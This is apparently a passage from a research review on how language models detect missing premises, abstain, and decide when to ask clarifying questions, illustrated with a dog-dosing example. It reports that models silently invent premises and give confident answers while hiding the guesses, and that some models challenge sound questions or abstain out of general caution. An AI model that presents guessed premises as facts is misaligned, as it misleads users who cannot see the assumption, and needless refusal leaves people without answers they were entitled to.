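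Three of the models did much better when they reasoned in writing before answering. Their reasoning traces included the counts, and they then gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether they saw a full list or a summary. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were close to 64 in both forms, but GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full list. An agent deciding whether to collect more evidence would do well to write down how much it already has, since its current estimate may not reflect that amount.

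### Self-assessment and hidden states

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied two signals besides a model's confidence in its answer, both based on the model's own judgement. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability the model gives, before answering, that it can answer the question correctly. P(True) is the probability it gives, after answering, that its answer is true. Both mainly concern the model's own ability, so they could be low for a hard multiplication and high for a question whose missing premise the model has silently filled in.

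Models have some knowledge of whether they can answer a question correctly. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report, models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Their choices correlated with whether they had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test, but the correlation was never higher than 0.32, where 1 would be perfect self-knowledge.

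Slobodkin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's hidden states, the internal activations it computes while processing text, can be used to tell answerable from unanswerable questions even when the model confidently answers both. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) averaged a model's activations over a set of unanswerable questions and subtracted the average for answerable ones. The result is a direction in the space of activations, and the further a new question lies along it, the more likely the question is to be unanswerable.

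*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compared output confidence and hidden states on the same questions. The study covered five models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, all small by current standards. Wagner measured output confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, and took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the answer began. Wagner then trained a simple classifier on one source or the other to separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

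The results are in AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is again chance level and 1 is perfect separation. Unlike calibration, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling or halving them all would not change it.

Wagner used two collections of questions. SelfAware mixes ordinary factual questions with ones that have no definite answer, many of them philosophical. CREPE contains questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which presuppose something false. The table gives the range of scores across the five models.

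| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence, trained classifier | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(IK) | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking whether a premise is false | – | 0.43–0.67 |
| Hidden states, trained classifier | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Words of the question only | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Differences in vocabulary explain much of the near-perfect hidden-state scores on SelfAware. A bag-of-words classifier (last row), which sees only which words a question contains and uses no language model, reached 0.87. SelfAware's unanswerable questions come from different sources from the answerable ones and use different words, so a classifier can do well by recognising philosophical language. In CREPE, both kinds of question come from the same forum, and the bag-of-words score falls to 0.59. The hidden-state score falls to about 0.7, which is still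 better than any score obtained from the models' outputs. A simpler classifier, using the same subtraction of averages as Lavi and colleagues, did slightly better, at 0.74 to 0.78.

Some of the signal carries over between types of question. A classifier trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE. In a test with Gemma alone, it scored 0.76 at telling questions about real countries from questions about invented ones. Output confidence scored higher on that test, at 0.90, because unfamiliar names lowered the model's confidence. Output confidence fails mainly when a model answers an unanswerable question fluently.

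Wagner also divided the SelfAware questions into answerable ones that the model got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. For Gemma, average output confidence on a standardised scale was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. Confidence therefore separated right answers from the rest, but differed only slightly between wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions. The hidden-state classifier's averages for the same three groups were 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90, so it separated the unanswerable questions but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It still grouped wrong answers with right ones when Wagner trained it without any wrong answers.

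### Using two thresholds

Because the two signals detect different problems, Wagner proposes giving each its own threshold. The model answers only if the question's answerability score is at least τ_A and the model's confidence in its answer is at least τ_C. Wagner wanted the thresholds to let through at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the model's wrong answers, while keeping as many correct answers as possible. Wagner chose the thresholds on one part of the data and used a second part to check, with 90% confidence, that both error rates stayed within their limits.

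With Llama 3.1 8B, the two-threshold policy passed this check and kept 12 of the 16 correct answers (75%) in a third part of the data. A confidence threshold alone also passed, but kept only 5 (31%). These percentages are imprecise because there were so few correct answers. A learned formula that merged the two signals into one score kept 13, but it does not allow separate control of the two kinds of error. The two-threshold policy also passed with the 14-billion-parameter model, keeping 47% of correct answers, and failed with the three smaller models. The limit was very loose, since it allowed up to half of all wrong answers through, but the models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly, and there were too few examples to verify a stricter limit.

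Telling a model to look for false premises was a poor substitute for a good signal, because the models also challenged many sound questions. Wagner gave Llama 3.1 8B 120 CREPE questions with false presuppositions and 120 sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, it challenged none of the false presuppositions. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. In one case it wrongly objected that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". Qwen2.5 7B did no better than chance, challenging 76% of the false presuppositions and 78% of the sound questions.

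Wagner then used the hidden-state classifier to decide which questions should get the instruction. Llama challenged 42% of the false presuppositions and 14% of the sound questions. The share of its challenges that targeted false presuppositions rose from 56% to 75%, but it missed more of them. When the same number of questions was chosen at random, Llama challenged 26% of the false presuppositions and 20% of the sound questions. Noticing a false presupposition also does not guarantee a good correction. With the instruction on every question, an automatic check confirmed a correct challenge for only 47% of Llama's false-presupposition questions.

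Neither collection is mainly about missing premises. Many SelfAware questions would stay unanswerable whatever the user added, and a CREPE question requires someone to correct a belief, whereas the dog owner only has to supply a weight. Kamiński and colleagues tested their probes on mathematics problems that are closer to the dog case. Wagner's results are still a reason not to rely on output confidence alone, because a model that answers fluently despite a false presupposition may well do the same when a premise is missing.

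### Where the uncertainty comes from

An agent that detects its own uncertainty still has to decide how to respond. Researchers often divide uncertainty into aleatoric, which comes from chance or from the input, and epistemic, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as one learns more. Uncertainty about the dog's weight fits neither category well, because more training would not teach a model what this particular dog weighs, but the agent could find out by asking the owner.

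In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) divide uncertainty into three kinds, each with its own remedy. To measure ambiguity in the input, they reword the question five times. If the answers change, the agent should ask for clarification. To measure gaps in the model's knowledge, they compare answers from five versions of the model with slightly different training. Disagreement suggests looking the answer up. To measure randomness in the model's word choice, they ask the identical question repeatedly, and the remedy is to change the settings for generating text.

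These measures predicted errors unevenly. On trivia questions, rewording had an AUROC of 0.71 for Llama 3 8B and 0.76 for Gemma 3 27B, but comparing versions of the model was no better than chance. On school mathematics problems, none of the measures scored above 0.60. A more basic problem is that rewording a question does not supply its missing premise. If a model assumes every time that the dog weighs 12 kg, it will answer "60 mg" to all five wordings and appear to have no uncertainty about the input.

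The differences between a model's answers can also help identify the source of the uncertainty. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) collected ten answers to each question and had a second model explain why they differed. When they asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others Arthur Meighen, who took over that month. The answers differed because "in 1920" could refer to either man, not because the model lacked the relevant facts. For other questions, the second model attributed the differences to a lack of knowledge, or to both ambiguity and a lack of knowledge.

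To test these diagnoses, Nan and colleagues clarified each question and measured how much the entropy of the answers fell. For Llama 3 8B on a set of ambiguous questions, it fell by 37% when the diagnosis was ambiguity alone, 28% when it was both ambiguity and a lack of knowledge, and 24% when it was a lack of knowledge alone. This order is as expected, but the differences are modest, and the researchers had no independently verified causes to compare with the diagnoses.

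The method can also identify a missing fact. For physics questions on which GPT-4o had been uncertain, Nan and colleagues searched the web for the fact that the second model had identified, then added a short passage about it to the question. Accuracy rose from 30% to 72%. For Llama 3 8B, it rose only from 28% to 35%, and many of the remaining errors in a sample of questions came from faulty logic or calculation. The method examines a question only when the ten answers disagree, so it would never examine one on which the model makes the same assumption every time.

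An earlier method by Hou and colleagues (2023) deliberately creates the differences. It generates several clarified versions of a question and compares the model's answers to them. If the answers are consistent for each version but differ between versions, the uncertainty comes from the question. For the dog, the versions could specify weights of 5, 12 and 30 kg, and the answers would be 25, 60 and 150 mg. This would reveal that the weight is missing even if the model always answers "60 mg" to the original question, but only if the clarified versions vary the weight.

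## Noticing that something is missing and answering anyway

A model can write in its reasoning trace that a premise is missing and still give a definite answer. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, give the example of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the question omits the opening rate. The last 20 minutes cost $4, so the premises support only a conditional answer of 4 + 16r dollars, where r is the opening rate in dollars per minute. Reasoning models routinely note within a few sentences that this rate is missing, then assume one, write thousands of tokens (word fragments) and report an exact sum. A model that assumes 25 cents will answer "$8", and the user cannot tell that the 25 cents was a guess.

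The invented values tend to be plausible. In an example from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model calculated the savings on a household appliance by adding a $9.99 handling charge that the question never mentioned. Some models in the study instead kept going over the problem until they reached the 10,000-token limit, often after recognising that it had no answer. Both count as failures to abstain, but only the first gives the user a false answer.

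### Measuring the gap

Gu and colleagues use three rates, all for underdetermined questions. The detection rate is the share of questions on which the trace recognises that something is missing. The overall abstention rate is the share on which the final answer abstains. Abstention given detection is

(questions with both detection and abstention) / (questions with detection).

Gu and colleagues first tested closed and open models, which abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underdetermined questions, though they did well on solvable ones. The researchers then trained two open models by reinforcement learning on a mixture of complete and incomplete problems, rewarding them for abstaining when a premise was missing. They call this "plain" reinforcement learning because it does not prescribe how the model should reason. The table gives the results in per cent.

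| Model | Detection | Abstention | Abstention given detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, before | 45.3 | 18.6 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, after | 64.7 | 52.7 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, before | 52.9 | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, after | 77.8 (or 69.4) | 63.6 | 81.7 (or 91.7) |

The paper gives two detection rates for Qwen3 after training, 77.8% in its text and 69.4% in its tables. The last column, which is abstention divided by detection, depends on which rate is right. Gu and colleagues justify this shortcut by checking 200 abstaining responses, all of which had identified the missing condition.

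Before training, both models abstained in only about two-fifths of the cases where they detected a gap. But undetected gaps caused more of the failures. The DeepSeek model missed the gap in 54.7% of questions, and noticed it but answered anyway in another 26.7%, so abstaining whenever it noticed a gap would have fixed only a third of its failures.

Li and Gu found a different balance in the smaller Qwen3-4B. The model identified the problem in its trace for nearly four-fifths of 404 unanswerable questions, but in 42.7% of those cases it still gave an unsupported answer. These cases made up about a third of all the questions and more than half of the model's failures. One possible reason for the difference is that Gu and colleagues included MediQ, the medical cases on which models hardly ever abstain, and Li and Gu did not.

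### What researchers found in 2025

AbstentionBench, which includes MediQ, provided the first broad evidence that training models to reason can make them abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models. They took most of the datasets from earlier research and made three by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They used another language model to classify each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

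Abstention fell by 24% on average after reasoning training, but this average covers only two comparisons. One was between Llama 3.3 70B and a version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the other was between Qwen2.5 32B and a reasoning version called s1.1. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning versions answered more questions correctly.

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With a higher limit, its answers were more accurate, but it abstained about as often on one set of mathematics problems with missing information and less often on another. The Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs showed the same trend. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, so longer reasoning may not harm abstention in every model.

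Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, looked more closely at what models do with the extra tokens. They built four datasets in April 2025:

- 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?"
- 300 elementary word problems, each paired with the question from a different problem, so that a story about cookies might end by asking about pencils
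- 582 school mathematics problems with one number removed
- 58 competition problems with one necessary premise removed

People checked the word problems and the school problems to exclude any that still had an answer. The table shows the results for the 582 school problems. Of the seven models, only the last four have special training in reasoning.

| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, premise missing | Abstention, premise missing |
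|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing, whereas the others wrote slightly less. DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response on these problems, compared with about four on complete ones. Most of the reasoning models also abstained less, but o1 abstained more than any other model in the table, so long traces do not always accompany low abstention. Every model did badly on the competition problems, with or without reasoning training. The highest abstention rate was 38.5%, perhaps because seeing that a premise is missing takes some mathematics.

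### Newer models

These models are now well out of date, but researchers have found the same pattern in several newer small and medium-sized ones. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to abstain if so. The reasoning models were still worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining, a result that came from four of the six pairs. (Reasoning training also tends to improve answers, which widens the difference between the two scores even if abstention stays the same.)

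Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave some of the questions to people and analysed the responses of 83 participants. People recognised unanswerable questions more often than any of the reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The models' traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, although the models had typically identified the missing information within the first quarter.

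Larger models did not always abstain more. In Li and Gu's tests, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters abstained on 53.5%, 47.0% and 47.8% of unanswerable questions.

There is less evidence about the strongest current models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the researchers replaced the correct option with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant only for Fable 5.1 and Astra, which had the largest increases. When the correct option was present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for Astra, so a high abstention rate can reflect general caution more than an ability to tell when the correct answer is unavailable. However, these questions do not lack premises, and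 the results do not include how often a model noticed the problem and answered anyway.

A closer example is Gemini 3 Pro's verdict on the man with pancreatitis, described earlier.

### Recognising ambiguity only when asked

Models also fail to act on ambiguity that they can recognise. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, all of them old by now, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA. Of these questions, 575 were ambiguous, and many of those were close to having a missing premise. For example, "Who was the president?" needs a year. Su and Cardie asked each model to answer the questions and, separately, to judge whether each one was ambiguous.

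Most models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. When asked to answer the questions, they typically did so more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions.

This evidence is weaker than it appears because several models also labelled more than half of the unambiguous questions as ambiguous, so part of their success came from overusing that label. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and recognised only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous questions. The instruction to answer may also have discouraged models from asking for clarification.

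Su and Cardie then added Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question, and the models asked for clarification even less often. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but they did not help models recognise ambiguity, and some models became worse at it. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated a relevant passage as a sign that the question had an answer. An agent that searches before it replies risks making the same mistake, since a search for "president" will return a president whether or not the user has specified a year.

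### What a remark in a trace shows

The size of the gap between detection and abstention depends on what counts as detection. Fan and colleagues split each trace into steps and used GPT-4o to identify any that expressed doubt about whether the problem was solvable. On the school problems with a number removed, they found such a step in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces, on average at about the second step, and in 100% of s1.1's. These rates are much higher than the 45% to 53% that Gu and colleagues found for their untrained models, probably in part because a single doubtful remark counted as detection.

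A model that doubts every question will also doubt those that lack a premise. Fan and colleagues' figures cover only questions with missing premises, so we can't tell from them how often the same models doubted solvable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found that counting expressions of uncertainty in the trace as abstention wrongly included more answerable questions, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. A doubt such as "Wait, is the rate given?" may therefore be a habit of style rather than a sign that the model has noticed a missing premise.

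Li and Gu set a stricter standard. Their judge was given only the question and the trace, not the final answer, and counted a trace only if it explicitly identified a missing premise, an ambiguity or an inconsistency. General hesitation did not count, so the 42.7% for Qwen3-4B is better evidence of recognition than a count of doubtful remarks would be.

Another approach, used by Liu and colleagues, is to stop a trace partway through and ask for an answer immediately. When interrupted, models could abstain correctly in more than half of the cases where they would have gone on until they ran out of tokens, and in a smaller but notable share of the cases where they would have invented an answer. The researchers also asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were correct. But a model learns from that request that something is wrong with the question,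 so a correct explanation does not prove that it had already noticed.

Hidden states provide evidence that does not depend on the model's wording. Li and Gu trained probes on Qwen3-4B's activations, and these separated solvable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.957. They then trained the model on a single example, a method covered later. When the model recognised a gap, it still answered 4.5% of the time, down from 42.7% before the training. The same probes scored 0.955, which suggests that the model acted more often on information about solvability that it already had.

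A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) tested for this with mathematics and code prompts that have no valid result, such as cot(−540°). They found a direction in the activations that separated these prompts from valid ones, then pushed the activations along it. This changed whether models treated a prompt as invalid, in the clearest cases 33 to 52 percentage points more often than pushing in a random direction. The direction had almost nothing in common with the one that makes models refuse harmful requests, so training a model to refuse such requests may not help it decline impossible questions. Du and Hu's main claims cover only impossible questions, not missing premises.

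"Noticed" is a fair description of the clearest traces, but it is a guess when a trace is full of hedges. A detection rate also means little without the rate of false alarms on solvable questions.

### Why models answer anyway

One explanation is that training on solvable problems rewards only definite answers, so a model can earn reward by guessing but never by abstaining. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) cites this kind of reward as one reason models answer underdetermined questions confidently.

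The same reasoning may explain why some of the gap remained after Gu and colleagues' plain reinforcement learning. Their main reward gave 1 point for abstaining when a premise was missing and 1 point for a correct answer to a complete question. Abstaining on a complete question cost 1 point, and any other answer scored 0. Let q be the probability that a premise is missing, and p the chance of answering correctly if nothing is missing. The average rewards are

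answering: (1 − q) × p

abstaining: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

If p is 0.9, abstaining has a higher average reward than answering only when q is above about 0.66. At q = 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for answering and 0.2 for abstaining. A model trained this way could therefore correctly write that a premise is probably missing and still get a higher average reward by answering.

Kirichenko and colleagues found direct evidence that rewards matter. They tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, and found that abstention fell after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. But on questions with missing context, it had already fallen sharply in an earlier stage, when the model learned from example responses. Fan and colleagues also showed that a model can learn the behaviour by imitation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses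 to the formulas with undefined variables. Afterwards, it wrote longer responses to school mathematics problems, especially those with a missing premise, and abstained less.

A second explanation is that the model's early guess influences everything after it. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, made models answer without reasoning, then let them reason normally. When the initial guesses were further from the final answer, their reasoning traces were 21% to 43% longer in the main tests. In another test, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a model had reached its first answer. This shortened the remaining reasoning by 31% to 53%, which suggests that rereading the question had been reviving the original guess.

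This could explain why models repeat the same reasoning when a premise is missing, but it doesn't explain their invented answers well. Dang and colleagues used only solvable problems, and the final answer usually followed the reasoning rather than the initial guess. On one set of competition problems, DeepSeek-R1's immediate answers were right 3.3% of the time, and its answers after reasoning were right 76.7%.

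*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) describes a related effect inside the network. In Qwen 3.5 4B, earlier layers built up a commitment to answer, and a signal in favour of abstaining appeared in the late layers but was too weak to reverse it. This finding shows where the decision goes wrong, but not why training produced such a strong commitment.

The third explanation is that models have learned to treat questions as solvable. Li and Gu in effect tested this by adding two sentences to the prompt, telling the model to answer if the information was sufficient and to abstain if it was not. The sentences added no facts about the problems, yet abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 53.5% to 69.6% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, from 47.0% to 74.8% for the 4-billion version and from 47.8% to 78.7% for the 8-billion version. Accuracy on solvable questions fell by about two points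 at most. The larger models gained more, which suggests that they were better at spotting gaps but did not treat abstaining as an option until the prompt mentioned it.

This expectation is often sensible, because people who type in a textbook problem have usually copied all of it. A solver who keeps questioning the premises resembles McCarthy's listener, who wanted to know about the bridge. But the expectation cannot be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues' prompt forbade extra assumptions and told models how to say "I don't know", yet abstention rates on their main set of unanswerable problems ranged from only 17% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 54% for Qwen3-14B.

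The first and third explanations fit together, because training only on solvable problems would teach a model that problems are solvable. They also have the most evidence. The early guess probably lengthens the traces more than it increases the number of invented answers.

### When an assumption is reasonable

An answer can go beyond the premises and still be acceptable. "$8, if the first 16 minutes cost 25 cents each" is more useful than "I don't know", and "$4 plus 16 times the opening rate" is better still. From either answer, the user can see which premise is missing and how it affects the result. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* counts conditional answers as good responses, along with clarifying questions and abstentions.

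Other scoring rules are stricter. The people who checked Gu and colleagues' judge were told to count a response that assumed an unstated condition as a failure to abstain. During training, the judge for incomplete questions also marked "a number or formula with variables" as a failure, so 4 + 16r would have received no credit. Some responses counted as "noticed the gap and answered anyway" may therefore have stated their assumption openly. This is much less of a concern for Kirichenko and colleagues' results, because their broader definition of abstention includes caveats.

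People make assumptions too. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that participants who answered an unanswerable question had often assumed something from their own lives. Asked "Who is the prime minister?", for example, they might name the prime minister of the country they lived in. When an agent knows the user's location, naming that country's prime minister probably answers the question the user meant, and the user can easily spot and correct a wrong guess.

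Guessing a dog's weight is different, because the owner may not realise that the "60 mg" dose depends on a guess, and a wrong dose could harm the dog. If the model can ask for the weight, it should. Otherwise, it should state the assumed weight in its reply so that the owner can correct it. If the model mentions the assumption only in its trace, the owner won't see it when the software hides the trace.

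## Flagging the gap, choosing what to ask and knowing when to stop

If a dog's owner asks about a dose without giving the dog's weight, an agent could reply in five ways. The table follows the categories in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, with some names changed.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Silent fabrication | "Give her 60 mg." |
| Stated assumption | "Give her 60 mg, assuming she weighs 12 kg." |
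| Abstention | "I can't give a dose without knowing her weight." |
| Conditional answer | "Give her 5 mg for each kilogram she weighs." |
| Clarifying question | "How much does she weigh?" |

To count as an abstention, a reply has to recognise that the question is underdetermined, so a bare refusal is not enough.

The table runs from worst to best in the study's ranking. The study also uses this ranking to set rewards in its training method. On its Missing-Premise Benchmark of 274 problems, a silent fabrication scores 0 and each step down the table adds 25, up to 100 for a clarifying question. GPT-5 averaged 20, and the other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, averaged between 4 and 12. All of these models are old now, but their scores are still low, since a model that stated its assumption every time would have scored 25.

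Some of the problems lack a premise only on a very strict reading. One defines a symbol for the sum of a number's factors, but only for numbers below 10, then asks the model to apply it to 11. Most people would do so without hesitation, but the benchmark counts that as a mistake.

A fixed ranking also doesn't account for the situation. A clarifying question is of little use when an agent runs overnight and nobody is there to reply. The best response to the dog's owner is probably to give the rate per kilogram and then ask for the weight, but the scheme allows only one category for each response.

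### When a question is worth asking

Suppose an agent can either answer on an assumption or ask first. The assumption is right with probability p, a wrong answer costs L, and asking costs c, which includes the user's time and any delay. Answering at once costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs c, provided that the user knows the answer. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − p)L > c.

A user in London asks who the prime minister is, and the agent is 98% sure that the user means the British one. A wrong answer would take a minute to correct, and a clarifying question would take the user 15 seconds to deal with. Answering immediately would lead to an average of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 seconds spent on corrections, which is less than 15 seconds, so the agent should answer without asking.

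For the dog, suppose there is a 30% chance that an assumed weight of 12 kg is close enough to be safe, that a harmful dose would lead to a £400 vet's bill, and that a question takes 50p worth of the owner's time. Answering at once costs 0.7 × £400 = £280 on average, so the agent should ask. Rearranging the rule shows that asking is worthwhile whenever p is below 1 − c/L, which here is 99.9%. Models' stated confidence is often unreliable, but the agent doesn't need an accurate value of p to see that it is below this threshold.

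The rule is a simple case of the value of information described earlier. In the urn example, where a wrong guess leaves the player £2 worse off than a right one, the rule gives the same value for a look, £0.20.

Stating an assumption reduces the average harm from a mistake, to about a tenth if the owner would notice a wrong weight nine times out of ten. A conditional answer avoids the guess, as long as the owner can multiply by five, but an agent that has to order the tablets itself needs a number.

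The user may also be unable to answer. If the chance of a useful reply is r, and the agent keeps its assumption when it doesn't get one, it should ask when r(1 − p)L > c. An owner with no scales might give a good estimate half the time, and the question would still be worth £140.

The rule can mislead when more than one premise is missing. If the owner has left out both the weight and the prescribed rate, learning only one of them may leave the dose as uncertain as before. Neither question then seems worth asking on its own, even though asking both is worthwhile whenever (1 − p)L > 2c.

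OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, follows a similar logic without the numbers. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. The example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. In terms of the rule, deletion has a large L. Moving the files into a folder would depend on an equally uncertain reading of the request, but the user could easily undo it.

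thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in an earlier version of the spec, including one about stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions "when appropriate". The rule is a guideline, which OpenAI lets users and developers override, so a company that wants an agent to work without interruptions could tell it not to ask. The words "when appropriate" leave the model to judge whether a question is worth asking.

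### Naming what a document lacks

In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) developed identify-then-verify, a method for checking whether a document contains enough information to answer a question and, if not, identifying what is missing.

A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes five descriptions of the information the document lacks, with some randomness so that they vary. Another program turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selects the description most similar on average to the others. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then looks for the supposedly missing information in the document. If GPT-4o finds it, the method judges the document sufficient. If not, the method judges the document insufficient, and the selected description shows what to look for.

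The repetition is there because single runs often conflict. One document reported that the band Metallica's earnings rose to $43.1 million in 2004 thanks to a tour. Asked whether this was enough to say how much the tour earned, the model said yes in one run. In another it objected that the figure was for the band's total earnings. (The benchmark counts the document as sufficient, though the objection seems at least as reasonable.)

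Jain and Garimella compared their identify-then-verify method with two simpler ones: asking a model directly whether the document is sufficient, and asking it to answer the question or declare it unanswerable. Identify-then-verify was more accurate than both on nine of eleven sets of questions. The gain over the better of the two ranged from less than one percentage point on HotpotQA, where the answers mostly appear in the text, to 12 points on questions about BBC news articles, which more often require inference.

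The method did much worse on the other two sets. Its accuracy was 69.5% on SQuAD v2, compared with 82.9% for asking directly, and 57.6% on FaithEval, compared with 78.1%. The verification step accepted inferences that the benchmarks do not allow. One FaithEval question asks who owns the rail lines in the Australian state of Victoria. The edited document leaves out the statement that the government owns them but still names the companies that run the trains. The method wrongly inferred that those companies own the lines.

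When Jain and Garimella told GPT-4o to accept only explicit statements, accuracy rose to 84.1% on SQuAD v2 and 90.2% on FaithEval. This is weaker evidence than the original comparison, because they made the change after studying the errors on these datasets. In addition, none of the FaithEval documents they used contain the answer, so any stricter check was bound to score higher.

The method also has a logical weakness, because it checks for only one piece of information that might be missing. If GPT-4o finds that information in the document, the method classifies the document as sufficient, even though something else may be missing. It can also wrongly classify a document as insufficient when the missing information makes no difference, like the dog's exact weight in the 50 mg tablet example.

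### How many premises are missing

To avoid both mistakes, an agent has to consider which sets of facts would settle the question. The QuestBench benchmark (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) covers the simplest case, in which the agent needs to learn the value of only one variable. It contains logic, planning and arithmetic problems, and records the missing variable for each. Since one good question ends the exchange, QuestBench cannot test whether a model asks enough questions.

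Huang and colleagues extended the idea in August 2026 with a set of tests called MT-InfoSeek. Each problem again has variables, constraints, known values and a target. A set of unknown variables, excluding the target, is sufficient if learning their values would determine the target, whatever those values are. A sufficient set of k variables is minimal if no smaller set is sufficient, and k measures how much is missing. For the dog of unknown weight, k is 1. If the owner also leaves out the prescribed rate, k is 2.

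Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. The player knows that an animal can swim and that it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The player can ask whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. Telling all four animals apart takes all three questions, so k is 3. Without the question about feathers, for example, the answers for a penguin and a turtle are the same.

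The player may still need fewer questions in a particular game. If the player first asks whether the animal has gills and the answer is yes, it is a shark. If the answer is no, the player can ask whether it lays eggs, which a dolphin does not, and then whether it has feathers, which separates a penguin from a turtle. Huang and colleagues therefore say that a shark takes one question and a penguin three.

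The penguin is a poor example, however, because a player who asked about feathers first would identify it at once. It therefore needs only one question by the researchers' definition. The turtle is the animal that can need all three, since it has neither gills nor feathers and some sharks also lay eggs.

The example also gives an exact rule for stopping. The player should stop asking as soon as only one animal fits the answers so far. Stopping earlier means guessing, and any further question is wasted.

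### What models ask for

MT-InfoSeek contains 5,251 problems in five areas: logic, arithmetic, gene regulation, medical diagnosis and the game of 20 questions. In the logic problems, the model is given rules such as "if Alice is plain and proud, then she is smart", along with some facts about Alice, and has to work out whether she has a certain trait. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or early 2026, so the best current ones may do better.

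Huang and colleagues first asked models how many more facts each logic problem needed, with 0 to 4 and "not sure" as the options. Models answered that nothing was missing in only 0.6% of problems, but they were much worse at counting the missing facts. Across 17 models and settings, average accuracy was 81% when one fact was missing, 42% when two were and 24% when three were. The best three models reached 50% to 52% with two missing facts. In those problems, underestimates were more than four times as common as overestimates, although the options included two numbers below the right answer and two above it.

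The 0.6% figure comes from an easier test than the much worse detection rates described earlier. The prompt asked directly whether facts were missing, and every problem in the results had a gap, so a model that always reported one would have scored perfectly on this measure.

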